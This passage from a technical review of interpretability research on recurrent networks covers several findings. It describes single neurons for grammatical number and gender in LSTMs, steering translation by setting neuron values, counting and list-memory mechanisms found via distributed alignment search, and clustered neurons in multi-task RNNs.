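| Connection from neuron 1150 | To plural neuron 776 | To singular neuron 988 |
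|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While neuron 1150 is positive, it pushes the number neurons' forget gates towards 1, which keeps their old content, and their input gates towards 0, which blocks new content. When it turns negative after the verb, both effects reverse and the number neurons can store the number of a new subject. The two number neurons also tend to close each other's gates, which helps prevent the network from storing "singular" and "plural" at once.

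The evidence in this case is unusually complete because activations, ablations and weights all support the same explanation. It is weakest for the syntax neuron. That neuron's weights are exceptional, but it was not among the neurons whose removal alone consistently reduced accuracy to chance. The ablation evidence is for the whole group, so other neurons may be able to control the gates without the syntax neuron. Cutting only the four connections in the table would test this more directly.

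### Number at short distances

Ablating a single neuron did not impair performance on the easiest sentences, such as "The boy probably greets the guy", so the network has another source of information about number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the activity of all neurons except 776 and 988 at the subject, then applied it to later words.

The classifier worked well for a few words, up to the "the" before the second noun. At the second noun, its score fell to about zero on a scale where 0.5 is chance, which means it was reliably wrong. The other neurons had switched to encoding the grammatical number of the most recent noun.

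Ten neurons in the second layer behaved this way individually and also had separate output weights to singular and plural verbs. Ablating all ten together harmed agreement in the easy sentences more than ablating ten random neurons (p < 0.01). These neurons may also cause some of the network's mistakes, since the two long-distance neurons nearly always held the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb.

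Number is therefore stored redundantly, as sentiment was, but some copies last longer than others. A classifier trained on the hidden state at "boy" would detect number in many neurons, which might suggest that 776 and 988 were dispensable. Only sentences in which the network must remember number across a second noun reveal that they are needed.

### Sentences with two subjects to remember

If only one or two neurons can store a noun's grammatical number while other nouns intervene, a network should fail when it has to store two different numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They used an existing LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights.

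The long-distance neurons appeared again, with some variation. In the original Italian network, neuron 815 was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, so it alone encoded the distinction that the English network split between two neurons. Neurons with storage and gate activity like that of the English ones appeared in 19 of the 20 networks, and 7 of those 19 networks used a single neuron with opposite signs for singular and plural.

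The Italian networks also depended less on any single neuron. Ablating neuron 815 lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for a plural subject followed by a singular noun, and from 98% to 95% for the reverse. No single ablation brought any of the 20 networks to chance, so the researchers ranked the neurons by their individual effects and removed the top ones together. For plural subjects, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals, and every network reached chance with fewer than four.

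Removing still more neurons lowered accuracy for plural subjects to about 10%, which means the networks nearly always chose the singular verb. They did better throughout on singular subjects, even when a plural noun came between the subject and the verb. The networks seem to use the singular by default when no neuron signals a plural, so they need little dedicated memory for it.

The main test used sentences like "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid...". The network must store the plural number of "sons" until "avoid" and, in the meantime, the singular number of "girl" until "loves". The number neuron stored the number of the outer subject, "sons", throughout the inner clause. As predicted, the networks did badly on the inner verb when the two subjects differed in number. They tended to give it the number of the outer subject, which put their accuracy below chance.

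Two comparisons support this explanation. When the inner subject was right next to its verb ("The sons that the girl loves avoid..."), the original network made many errors but stayed above chance, as expected if the short-distance neurons took over. When one clause followed the other instead of being nested inside it, the network made almost no errors. In those sentences, the number neuron returned to baseline after the first verb and then stored the second subject's number.

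Lakretz and colleagues asked 61 Italian-speaking students to spot wrong verb forms in the same kinds of sentence. Like the network, the students made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, but they stayed slightly above chance where the network fell below it. The result for the networks strongly supports the account of the number neurons, because an analysis of a few neurons predicted a particular mistake in sentences that were not used to find those neurons.

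### Grammatical gender

Gender is a further test because it usually can't be worked out from a noun's meaning. In the same Italian networks, ablating the three neurons most important for gender brought average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun, and to 52% for the reverse.

Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, repeated the exercise in French with eight LSTMs, again with 1,300 neurons each. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the adjective has to agree with the feminine "robe", not the masculine "sac". They varied the number of words between the noun and the adjective from zero to eleven, and also tested past participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell").

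Each network had between one and five neurons whose individual removal significantly disrupted agreement, in some constructions by more than 40%. In the network described in most detail, neuron 1098 mattered for gender generally, neuron 870 for the gender of plural nouns, and neuron 958 for sentences with long gaps or an intervening noun. The same neurons mattered for both adjectives and participles, so they seem to track gender itself rather than one type of word ending.

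Training apparently produces a few gender neurons reliably, but their functions vary between networks. Three of the eight networks had a single neuron for gender in both singular and plural nouns. Three others had one neuron for the gender of singular nouns and another for that of plural nouns.

The ablations impaired feminine agreement much more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues infer that masculine is a default, like the singular in Italian. But the Italian networks showed no default gender, so the pattern may depend on the language or the training text.

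Sukumaran and colleagues study whether transformers have similar neurons. Some do, but these neurons serve a different function, because a transformer can attend directly to the subject instead of storing its grammatical number. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes an example in the transformer Pythia-1b.

This 2026 analysis found that one attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words, carries the subject's number to the point where the model predicts the verb. A few neurons at that point promote singular or plural forms. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a transformer neuron that, much like the Italian neuron 815, promotes plural verbs when positive and singular verbs when negative. The transformer neuron reads the number only when the model predicts the verb, so it doesn't have to store it.

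Ablating too many neurons at once can hide this kind of specialisation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the 0.5% of a model's neurons most involved in agreement lowered performance on a grammar benchmark by 5.34%, against 0.97% for random neurons. With 5% of neurons removed, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the choice of neurons made much less difference.

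### Changing a translation by setting a neuron

If a neuron encodes tense or grammatical number, changing its value should change the network's output predictably. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues tried this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), using LSTMs that translated United Nations documents. An encoder LSTM reads the English sentence, and a decoder LSTM writes the translation from the encoder's hidden states.

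They trained 18 such systems and looked for encoder neurons whose activity closely matched that of a neuron in another system, expecting useful neurons to recur across systems. In an English–Spanish system, erasing the top 50 of 500 neurons on this measure lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence. Others tracked parentheses or tense, including a neuron that was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. It handled irregular forms such as "held" correctly, but it also responded weakly to nouns ending in "s", such as "videos".

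To change a property, the researchers set selected neurons at the relevant word to

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂),

where μ₁ is a neuron's average activation for the current property (say, past tense) and μ₂ its average for the desired one. With β = −1, the neuron takes its usual value for the desired property, and more negative values of β push it further. The best success rates in the English–Spanish system were 67% for turning past into present, 37% for number and 21% for gender. Changing tense cost about 2 BLEU points. For number and gender, the best results came from setting five neurons, and adding more did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that these two properties are more widely distributed.

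In one example, a small change to a neuron that tracks grammatical number turned "Las partes interesadas" ("the interested parties") into "La parte interesada". The article and adjective changed along with the noun, presumably because the decoder tends to produce grammatical text. A larger change produced "Gran útil", which is singular but nonsensical.

Some of the tense examples needed extreme values, such as −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1, so these settings are far outside the range the decoder normally receives. They show that the decoder responds to the neuron, but they are weaker evidence of how it uses the neuron in ordinary translation. The researchers changed the activations only after the encoder had finished processing the input, so unlike the ablations of the number neurons, the experiment didn't test whether other encoder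 neurons depended on these ones.

### Neurons for particular labels

The networks described so far learned grammar as a by-product of predicting or translating text. In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) studied a 50-neuron LSTM trained directly to label names. It gave each word one of nine labels. Eight mark the word as beginning or continuing the name of a person, place, organisation or something else, and the ninth marks words that are not part of a name.

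Their measure of a neuron's sensitivity to a label combines activations with readout weights. They multiplied neuron i's activation by its weight to label j, averaged the product over words that received label j, and subtracted the average over all other words:

s(i, j) = mean[w(i, j) h(i), label j] − mean[w(i, j) h(i), other labels]

The score uses the product, so it doesn't depend on a neuron's arbitrary sign. But it measures only a neuron's direct effect on the current label, not its effect on other neurons at later words.

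Some neurons were sensitive to a single label. Neuron 10, for example, scored 1.05 for the beginning of a miscellaneous name and no more than 0.18 for any other label. Neuron 17 had high scores for two labels, the beginning of a place name (1.17) and the continuation of a miscellaneous name (1.29). Neuron 7 had no high scores. Each label had several sensitive neurons.

Xin and colleagues then ablated neurons cumulatively, starting with those most sensitive to a chosen label. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than on the others, while overall accuracy barely changed, perhaps partly because most words in news text aren't part of a name. Accuracy on a second label sometimes dropped when they removed a neuron that both labels shared. For example, removing neuron 38, which ranked high for both place names and organisations, reduced accuracy on both.

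Three more networks with different starting weights used different neurons, but their labels tended to share neurons in similar ways. The labels for the beginning and continuation of the same type of name usually relied on overlapping neurons. Neurons in these networks are specialised in that each label depends on a small group of them, but a neuron can belong to more than one group.

### Newer recurrent language models

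Lakretz and colleagues speculate that an LSTM's gates encourage it to store simple features in single neurons, which was also one of the guesses about the sentiment neuron. Some newer recurrent models offer a rough test of this idea because they share a gate among many parts of the hidden state instead of giving each cell its own.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, compared two versions of Mamba, a recurrent language model. Mamba's gate, Δ, sets how strongly each new token overwrites the hidden state. Mamba's channels are the closest counterpart to LSTM cells, although each channel holds several numbers instead of one. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own gate, while in Mamba-2, a group of channels called a head shares one.

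They looked for channels and heads whose gates responded strongly to the marker at the start of a text but not to line breaks, punctuation or whitespace. In the smallest Mamba-1 model, ablating these specialised channels raised the error on the next eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than ablating an equal number of random channels, which makes the correct token about 43 times less likely on average. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, the difference was 2.13 nats.

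In the largest Mamba-2 model (2.7 billion parameters), ablating the 254 specialist heads also did damage, as did ablating another set of 254 that shared only 13 heads with it. The researchers then excluded the 13 shared heads and ablated the rest of each set while the model predicted line breaks. Ablating one set raised the error by 6.58 nats more than ablating random heads did, and ablating the other raised it by 1.68 nats more, so two groups with no head in common both mattered. On the tokens after the start marker, only ablating the remaining specialist heads still did extra damage, so the evidence for two separate groups depends on what the model has to predict.

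The specialists' gates were also a poor guide to what the heads contributed. Disturbing the gate signal in the Mamba-2 heads changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output changed it by about 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Jiang and Zhang suggest that shared gates spread the work over overlapping groups. Grouping Mamba-1 channels at random was not enough to reproduce the pattern, which fits their suggestion, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also differ in other ways. Even in Mamba-1, the specialists were not uniquely important for every task. Ablating them stopped the larger model from retrieving a fact hidden in a long text, but so did ablating other channels with strong gate activity.

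Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that state-space models like Mamba lack the explicit neurons of transformers, and they study what they call activation subspaces instead. In a small Mamba model, they selected 668 of 768 subspaces based on how much each varied and what removing it did. Amplifying the selected subspaces improved results by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. The selection is useful for steering a model, but it includes 87% of the candidates, so it is not evidence of specialisation.

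There appear to be no comparable studies of single neurons in two other recent designs, RWKV and xLSTM. One obstacle is that their memory is a matrix, so a researcher looking for a number neuron would first have to decide what to count as a neuron. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) explains that in RWKV-6, each token adds to the matrix the products of every entry in one vector (the key) with every entry in another (the value), while older content decays. A single number in the matrix therefore belongs to a pair of entries and mixes contributions from many earlier tokens. The paper's analysis converts the matrix into a measure of how much each earlier token affects the current output, so it describes links between tokens rather than what individual neurons do. The model in *xLSTM 7B* (2025) also uses matrix memories, one for each of its heads.

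## Counting and memory tasks: single neurons or directions

A network that predicts ordinary text has to track many things, and nobody knows all of them. Researchers therefore also train recurrent networks on small artificial tasks, such as counting objects or repeating a list, where they know what the network has to remember. Even so, studies of similar tasks disagree about where the memory is. Some find it in groups of neurons and others only in directions, and in one kind of network neither description works.

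### Neurons that count down to a word

In *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2023), Lee, Wu and colleagues trained a network to write a line of text with a requested word at a requested position. One GRU, the encoder, reads a line from a book or song, followed by the requested word and position. Another GRU, the decoder, starts from the encoder's final hidden state and writes the next line. If the request is "moon" and 5, the fifth word of the new line should be "moon".

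The network did this correctly about 98% of the time, although nothing in its design is meant for counting. When the researchers fed the decoder random words in place of its own output, it still put the requested word in the right position 98.0% of the time. The hidden state must therefore carry both the word and the number of steps left.

To find the neurons responsible, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate two kinds of hidden state, such as those leading to "moon" and those leading to other words. They repeatedly discarded the neurons that helped the classifier least. To check that the network itself used the remaining neurons, they also estimated how much each one contributed to the output and dropped those that contributed little. Finally, they replaced the activations of the neurons that were left and checked whether the output changed as predicted.

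They did this for 50 common words and found four types of neuron for each. They identified the fourth type more directly, by multiplying each neuron's activation by its readout weight for the word.

| Type | Share of neurons | What the neurons do | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | 15–25% | Hold the word's identity until the step before output | Set to zero at that step | Accuracy falls to 10.7% (songs) or 20.0% (books) |
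| Counting | About 20% | Rise or fall steadily as the target step approaches | Replace with values from one to three steps earlier | The word comes that many steps late about 99% of the time |
| Triggering | 15–25% | Change sharply one step before output | Copy the changed values to an earlier step | The word comes early 90–94% of the time (books) |
| Outputting | About 20% | Give the word the highest probability | Set to zero just before the readout | Accuracy falls to about 0% |

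The countdown starts when the encoder reads the requested position. The average activation of the counting neurons drops, and it drops further for later positions. It then climbs by roughly the same amount at each step, so a deeper drop takes longer to recover from. Some counting neurons instead jump up and then decline. When the counting neurons reach the end of their range, the triggering neurons change.

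The triggering neurons act through the GRU's gates. They raise the storing neurons' reset gates, which lets the stored word influence new content, and they make the outputting neurons replace their old activations with that content. For the word "i", silencing the triggering neurons lowered the storing neurons' average reset gate from 0.86 to 0.59. The outputting neurons also kept a larger share of their old activation, 0.41 instead of 0.07.

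Setting a fifth of a network to zero can do general damage, so the most convincing results come from the counting neurons. Resetting only these neurons to their earlier values delays the word by a predictable number of steps, and general damage would not produce such a precise delay.

These groups are large, however, and each word has its own. With 50 words and at least 15% of neurons storing each, the average neuron belongs to more than seven storing groups. Some neurons also store a word and then help to output it. A neuron's function therefore depends on the word and the stage of the task. Lee and colleagues also note that individual neurons' activations don't seem to track the count closely, so the counter is a pattern over many neurons. That raises the question of whether a single direction would describe it better.

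### Swapping a count between two runs

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) looked for such directions. They trained GRUs and LSTMs, mostly with 128 neurons, on sequences of 1 to 20 objects followed by a signal, the same number of responses and an end marker. All the networks they analysed were more than 99% accurate.

A simple program could do this task with two variables, Count and Phase. Count goes up by one for each object and down by one for each response, and Phase records whether the signal has appeared. The program stops when Count reaches zero after the signal. Another program could keep separate totals of objects and responses and stop when they match.

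To find out whether a network contains variables like these, Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on two sequences, A and B. Pause each at some step and record the hidden states h_A and h_B.
2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix Q. Each of the resulting coordinates is a weighted combination of neurons, and the new axes are perpendicular to one another.
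3. Replace a chosen set of A's new coordinates with B's and leave the others alone.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network continue sequence A from there.
5. Compare its output with what the program would do if someone copied the corresponding variable from B to A.

As an equation, the altered hidden state is

h_new = Q⁻¹[(1 − D) Q h_A + D Q h_B],

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each of the others.

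Suppose sequence A so far contains one object and one response, so its Count is 0 and the network is about to stop. Sequence B so far contains three objects and no responses, so its Count is 3. If the swapped coordinates hold Count, the network should give three more responses in A before stopping.

At first Q is arbitrary and the swaps fail. Training adjusts Q, but not the network, until the outputs match the program's predictions on 10,000 example swaps. The score is the share of new swaps after which the network correctly produces every remaining response and the end marker.

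An example with two neurons shows why the rotation can matter. Suppose one neuron holds Count + Phase and the other holds Count − Phase, where Phase is −1 before the signal and 1 after it. If A has a Count of 2 and a Phase of 1, its neurons are at 3 and 1. If B has a Count of 5 and a Phase of −1, its neurons are at 4 and 6. Copying only the first neuron from B to A puts A's neurons at 4 and 1, which changes its Count to 2.5 and its Phase to 1.5. Copying half the sum of the two neurons, which equals Count, puts A's neurons at 6 and 4 instead, which changes its Count to 5 and leaves its Phase at 1.

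In networks trained with different symbols for objects and responses, swapping Count succeeded 94.6% of the time in GRUs and 99.3% in LSTMs. Swapping either of the rival program's two totals succeeded only 42% to 54% of the time. This comparison matters because a rotation of 128 neurons has 8,128 adjustable numbers, which might be enough for training to make any hypothesis fit.

The swapped subspace was large, though, with either 16 or 64 of the 128 dimensions, whichever worked better. Grant and colleagues also tried swapping Count along a single direction, using a more flexible map than a rotation. This succeeded 94.4% of the time in GRUs and 92.4% in LSTMs.

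Single neurons did much worse than a learned direction. In an LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons' activations closely followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time. The errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. Swapping a single learned direction in an LSTM of this size gave the predicted behaviour 82.6% of the time.

This result is a clear reason not to infer a neuron's function from its activations, but the comparison somewhat favours the direction. The researchers trained the direction to make the swap succeed, but chose the two neurons because their activations followed the count. A search for the best small group of neurons might have narrowed the gap, since swapping a well-chosen fifth of the neurons in the word-positioning network changed the count almost perfectly.

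Rotations also failed in one case. When objects and responses had the same symbol, swapping Count worked 95.8% of the time in LSTMs but only 37.0% in GRUs. In one of these GRUs, the hidden state moved along a line as objects appeared, jumped to the start of a parallel line at the signal, and continued in the same direction. Its speed on the second line depended on the number of objects, a dependence that neither program describes.

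Grant and colleagues then allowed any invertible linear map plus an offset instead of only a rotation, so the axes no longer had to be perpendicular. Count swaps in these GRUs now succeeded 99.1% of the time, but swaps of the rival program's totals also succeeded 97% to 98% of the time. Count is the difference between those totals, so a flexible linear map can often find both sets of variables. A third program, based on the speed of movement along the line, reached only 89.4%, so the map does not fit every program equally well. But a successful swap is weaker evidence of which variables the network uses when the map has more freedom. Grant and colleagues do not conclude that these GRUs have separate variables for Count and Phase.

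Even in the networks where rotations worked, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so Count was not quite like a number in a program.

### Items stored by size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs of six sizes to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Even the smallest, with 48 neurons, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

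The researchers first suspected that each position in the list had its own subspace. They tested this with a version of distributed alignment search in which training also assigns coordinates to positions. If they were right, swapping the third position's subspace between two lists, for example, should change only the third symbol. They then tried a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced exactly the intended list. Its last row shows a different kind of edit, explained below.

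| Number of neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| A subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| A scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Neither kind of subspace explained the two smallest networks. In the 64-neuron network, the update gates of all the neurons gradually closed together over the course of the list, so each new symbol changed the hidden state less than the one before. This suggested that the network records a symbol's position by the size of its contribution to the hidden state.

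Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that works this way, in which each symbol enters at 0.4 times the size of the previous one. Suppose symbol A adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and symbol B adds (0, 1). The list B, A, B then gives

(0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.16).

The second number is larger, so the model outputs B. It then receives B back as input and subtracts (0, 1), which leaves (0.4, 0.16). Now the first number is larger, so it outputs A and subtracts (0.4, 0). This leaves (0, 0.16), so it outputs B again. The scaling factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later symbols together can't outweigh the current one.

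No single neuron holds the third symbol in this example, because the second neuron's value of 1.16 combines contributions from the first and third symbols. No fixed direction holds it either, because B has the same direction wherever it appears in the list. The third symbol can be read only after the contributions of the first two are removed.

Adding 0.16 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)] to the original state still changes the third symbol without changing the others. The state becomes (0.56, 1), from which the model reads B, A, A. Csordás and colleagues trained this kind of edit for the real GRUs, with a learned pattern for each symbol and a learned scale for each position. It worked 87% of the time in the 64-neuron networks, but only 21% of the time when they fixed how the scale depended on position.

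Attempts to read the list from the hidden state support the same explanation. A linear classifier could recover the whole list from the final hidden state of a 64-neuron network only 1% of the time. A newly trained GRU decoder recovered it 98% of the time when it received its own outputs as input, but only 25% of the time without them. When the researchers trained 64-neuron networks from the start without that feedback, the networks stored pairs of symbols in subspaces, and swapping those subspaces worked 95% of the time. Since the method could find subspaces in these networks, its failure to find them in the original small networks was not just a weakness of the method.

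The network plausibly stores items by size because it has too few neurons to give each combination of symbol and position its own perpendicular direction. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and the network has only 64 neurons. If size indicates position, the network only needs to distinguish 30 directions, but it can only retrieve the items in sequence. It is unknown whether larger networks trained on realistic tasks ever use this method.

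The edit based on scale also worked 94% of the time in the 1,024-neuron networks, where each position has its own subspace, so a successful edit is not enough to identify how a network stores something. For the small networks, the failure of the subspace edits is just as important as the success of the edit based on scale.

In a 1,024-neuron network, by contrast, groups of neurons closed their gates sharply at different steps, and each group kept what it held when its gates closed. These groups are made up of actual neurons rather than rotated combinations of them, so groups of neurons with separate functions describe the largest network well. Neither neurons nor fixed directions describe the smallest networks, although all of the networks have the same design and learned the same task. Grant and colleagues also found that Count swaps tended to work better in wider GRUs. They suggest that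 with more neurons, different variables are more likely to end up in perpendicular subspaces.

### Recovering a program by changing the axes

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to convert trained recurrent networks into short Python programs automatically. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. That network's weights usually look random.

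MIPS then changes the axes of the hidden state. Where the update is linear, it chooses axes that make the recurrent matrix as close to diagonal as possible, so the new variables affect one another as little as possible. It also rounds weights that are very close to whole numbers.

In practice, the hidden states tend to form tight clusters. In tasks about whole numbers, the clusters often lie on a regular but slanted grid, and MIPS works out which numbers each point represents. In tasks about bits, each cluster stands for a combination of zeros and ones. MIPS lists how each input changes these values and looks for a simple formula that fits the list.

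For example, a network that added two binary numbers had four clusters, which represented the current output bit and the bit to carry. The resulting program used the ordinary method of adding column by column and carrying.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on some of the others because noise put a few hidden states in the wrong place on the grid. It also failed when networks stored continuous quantities, as they did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

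Changing the axes simplified the program extracted from a network that outputs the sum of the last five numbers. Without the change, the program had five variables that kept mixing with one another, along with unexplained constants such as 190 and 480, and its output was 483 minus one of the variables. With the change, each variable held one of the last five numbers and passed it on at the next step, and the output was their sum. Both programs came from the same network, but in the second all five variables look specialised.

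In these networks, the hidden state comes out of a linear layer, and ReLU acts only on intermediate layers within the update. The change-of-basis argument for linear networks therefore applies to them. It generally does not apply to GRUs, LSTMs or plain ReLU networks, so this result doesn't show that neurons in recurrent networks generally lack functions of their own. Michaud and colleagues suggest that mixed encodings are common because they far outnumber unmixed ones and later layers can easily undo the mixing.

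Even in the MIPS networks, a mild L1 penalty on the weights sometimes aligned the grid with the neurons' axes, so that individual neurons corresponded to the grid's directions.

The grids also help explain why rotations can fail. Michaud and colleagues found that networks usually stored several whole numbers along directions that were not perpendicular. A rotation can only produce perpendicular axes, so swapping one number would also change part of another. A more general linear map doesn't have this limitation.

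### The case for directions

The general argument for directions is that the readout and the next update both begin by taking weighted sums of the neurons. A weighted sum can extract a variable from fifty neurons as easily as from one, so training does not directly favour storing the variable in a single neuron. Spreading it across many neurons can also reduce the effect of noise, as the sentiment classifiers built on 100 random neurons showed.

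McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, made a strong version of this case in August 2026. Among other networks, they studied GRUs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. An encoder turned each list into a single hidden state E, and a decoder produced the answer from it. The researchers approximated E with one equation:

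E ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a letter and rᵢ is a vector for its position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The equation adds these products over all the letters in the list, then uses the matrix W and the constant b to turn the total into a hidden state.

They fitted the equation to the encoder's hidden states, then gave the decoder the equation's result instead of the real hidden state. When the equation used positions counted from both ends of the list, the decoder in each of ten GRUs reversed at least 99.98% of test lists perfectly. The approximation was poor when the equation ignored the order of the letters.

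McCoy and colleagues also used the equation to edit lists. To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, they subtracted the vector for "Z in third place" from the hidden state and added the one for "U in third place". Such edits worked almost perfectly in the GRUs, even though they changed every number in the hidden state. The equation also worked for many combinations of letter and position that the researchers had left out when fitting it, so it did more than store a separate vector for each combination.

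Storing items by size fits the same equation, because it also multiplies a pattern for each symbol by something that depends on position. The two studies use the same kind of edit, which subtracts the old item at a position and adds the new one. An item can therefore have a definite effect on the hidden state and be easy to edit even if it can't be read using any fixed direction.

The equation describes what the hidden state contains but not how the GRU computes it, and a researcher has to propose the possible positions in advance. An edit that changes every neuron also doesn't show that every neuron is needed, since a few might account for most of the effect. McCoy and colleagues argue only that studying single neurons won't be illuminating if a network's information doesn't line up with them. In transformers, the information sometimes does line up with single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues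 (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

The gates are the main reason to expect variables in GRUs and LSTMs to align somewhat with individual neurons. If a network stores a variable along the direction (1, 1), and the gates keep 0.9 of the first neuron's activation and 0.5 of the second's, the state becomes (0.9, 0.5). This equals 0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (1, −1), so part of the variable now lies along another direction. A network can prevent this by giving those neurons similar gate values, much as the 64-neuron GRUs did when they closed their gates together. It can also give each variable its own neurons, as the 1,024-neuron GRUs did.

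## Clusters of neurons in networks trained on many tasks

The networks that counted objects or repeated lists each learned a single task. A network that learns many tasks could have separate neurons for each one, use every neuron in all of them, or have groups of neurons for operations that several tasks share, such as remembering a direction. Trained networks range from clear groups for shared operations to almost complete mixing, depending on their activation function, their training and what the tasks require.

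### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, neuroscientists at New York University, Columbia and Stanford trained networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks at once. Most of the tasks come from experiments on animals. Each trial presents one or two stimuli, each with a direction on a circle and a strength. The stimuli arrive through two input channels, called modalities, which stand for something like motion and colour. The network must wait while a fixation input is on, and in most tasks it responds with a direction when that input switches off. One of 20 rule inputs stays on throughout the trial and identifies the task.

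| Family | Tasks | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | Respond in the direction of the stimulus |
| Anti | 3 | Respond in the opposite direction |
| Decision-making | 5 | Choose the stronger of two simultaneous stimuli |
| Delayed decision-making | 5 | Choose the stronger of two stimuli separated by a delay |
| Matching | 4 | Respond only if two successive stimuli match, or only if they don't |

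Leaving out noise, the hidden state changes according to

h(t+1) = 0.8 h(t) + 0.2 f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b),

so each neuron keeps 80% of its activation at every step. In the main experiments f was Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive.

To find out which tasks a neuron takes part in, the researchers ran the network on many different stimuli within one task. At each time step they calculated the variance of the neuron's activation across those stimuli, and then they averaged over time:

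TV(A) = mean over time of [variance of h(t) across the stimuli of task A].

This is the neuron's task variance for task A. If a neuron stays at 0 for half the stimuli and at 2 for the other half, its task variance is 1. If it stays at 5 whatever the stimulus, its task variance is 0. The measure therefore detects information about the stimulus, whatever form that information takes. It misses neurons that respond only to the rule or to the passage of time. It could miss a neuron like the LSTM's syntax neuron, which tracked the structure of a sentence and not the number of its subject.

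Each neuron has a list of 20 task variances. The researchers divided each list by its largest entry to show the neuron's relative involvement in the tasks, then grouped similar lists using k-means. This method starts with k provisional centres, assigns each neuron to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The researchers tried every k from 2 to 30 and kept the one that best separated the clusters. This gave about 15 clusters for the network they analysed in most detail.

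They then lesioned each cluster by setting all of its outgoing weights to zero, which for the rest of the network is the same as holding the neurons at zero. Lesioning one cluster mainly harmed performance on the Anti tasks. Two others were specialised for decisions about modality 1 and modality 2. Another cluster was selective in decision-making tasks both with and without a delay, which suggests that the network uses some of the same neurons to remember a stimulus and to weigh evidence. The clusters thus correspond more to operations shared by several tasks than to single tasks. Independently trained networks with the same settings gave similar results.

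The spared tasks are also evidence that these clusters weren't supplying constant signals that those tasks depended on, which task variance can't detect.

Neurons in a cluster take part in the same tasks but have different preferred directions, so their incoming and outgoing weights differ. The cluster as a whole specialises in an operation, and each neuron covers part of the circle of directions.

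### Comparing two tasks neuron by neuron

To compare a neuron's involvement in two tasks, the researchers used the fractional task variance:

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)).

A neuron with a task variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, so it is mostly selective in A. Equal variances give 0, and a neuron selective only in B scores −1. Because the measure is a ratio, variances of 0.0009 and 0.0001 would also give 0.8, so the researchers left out neurons that were barely active.

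Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and the distribution of scores for each pair shows how the two tasks share neurons. For a simple decision task and the Anti task, most neurons scored close to 1 or −1, so the two tasks used largely separate neurons. For decisions with and without a delay, the distribution was lopsided. Every neuron that was selective in the version without a delay was also selective in the delayed version, which suggests that the easier task used a subset of the harder task's neurons.

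The clearest case was a pair of context-dependent decision tasks. Both stimuli have a strength in each of two modalities, and the rule determines which modality counts. If the rule is "modality 1", the network must choose the stimulus stronger in modality 1, even if the other is stronger in modality 2. The distribution of scores for this pair had three peaks, corresponding to neurons used when modality 1 counts, neurons used when modality 2 counts, and neurons used equally in both tasks.

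Lesioning the context-1 neurons left the network unable to perform the context-1 task but did not impair its performance on the other decision tasks. Lesioning the context-2 neurons had the corresponding effect in context 2. Lesioning the shared neurons impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

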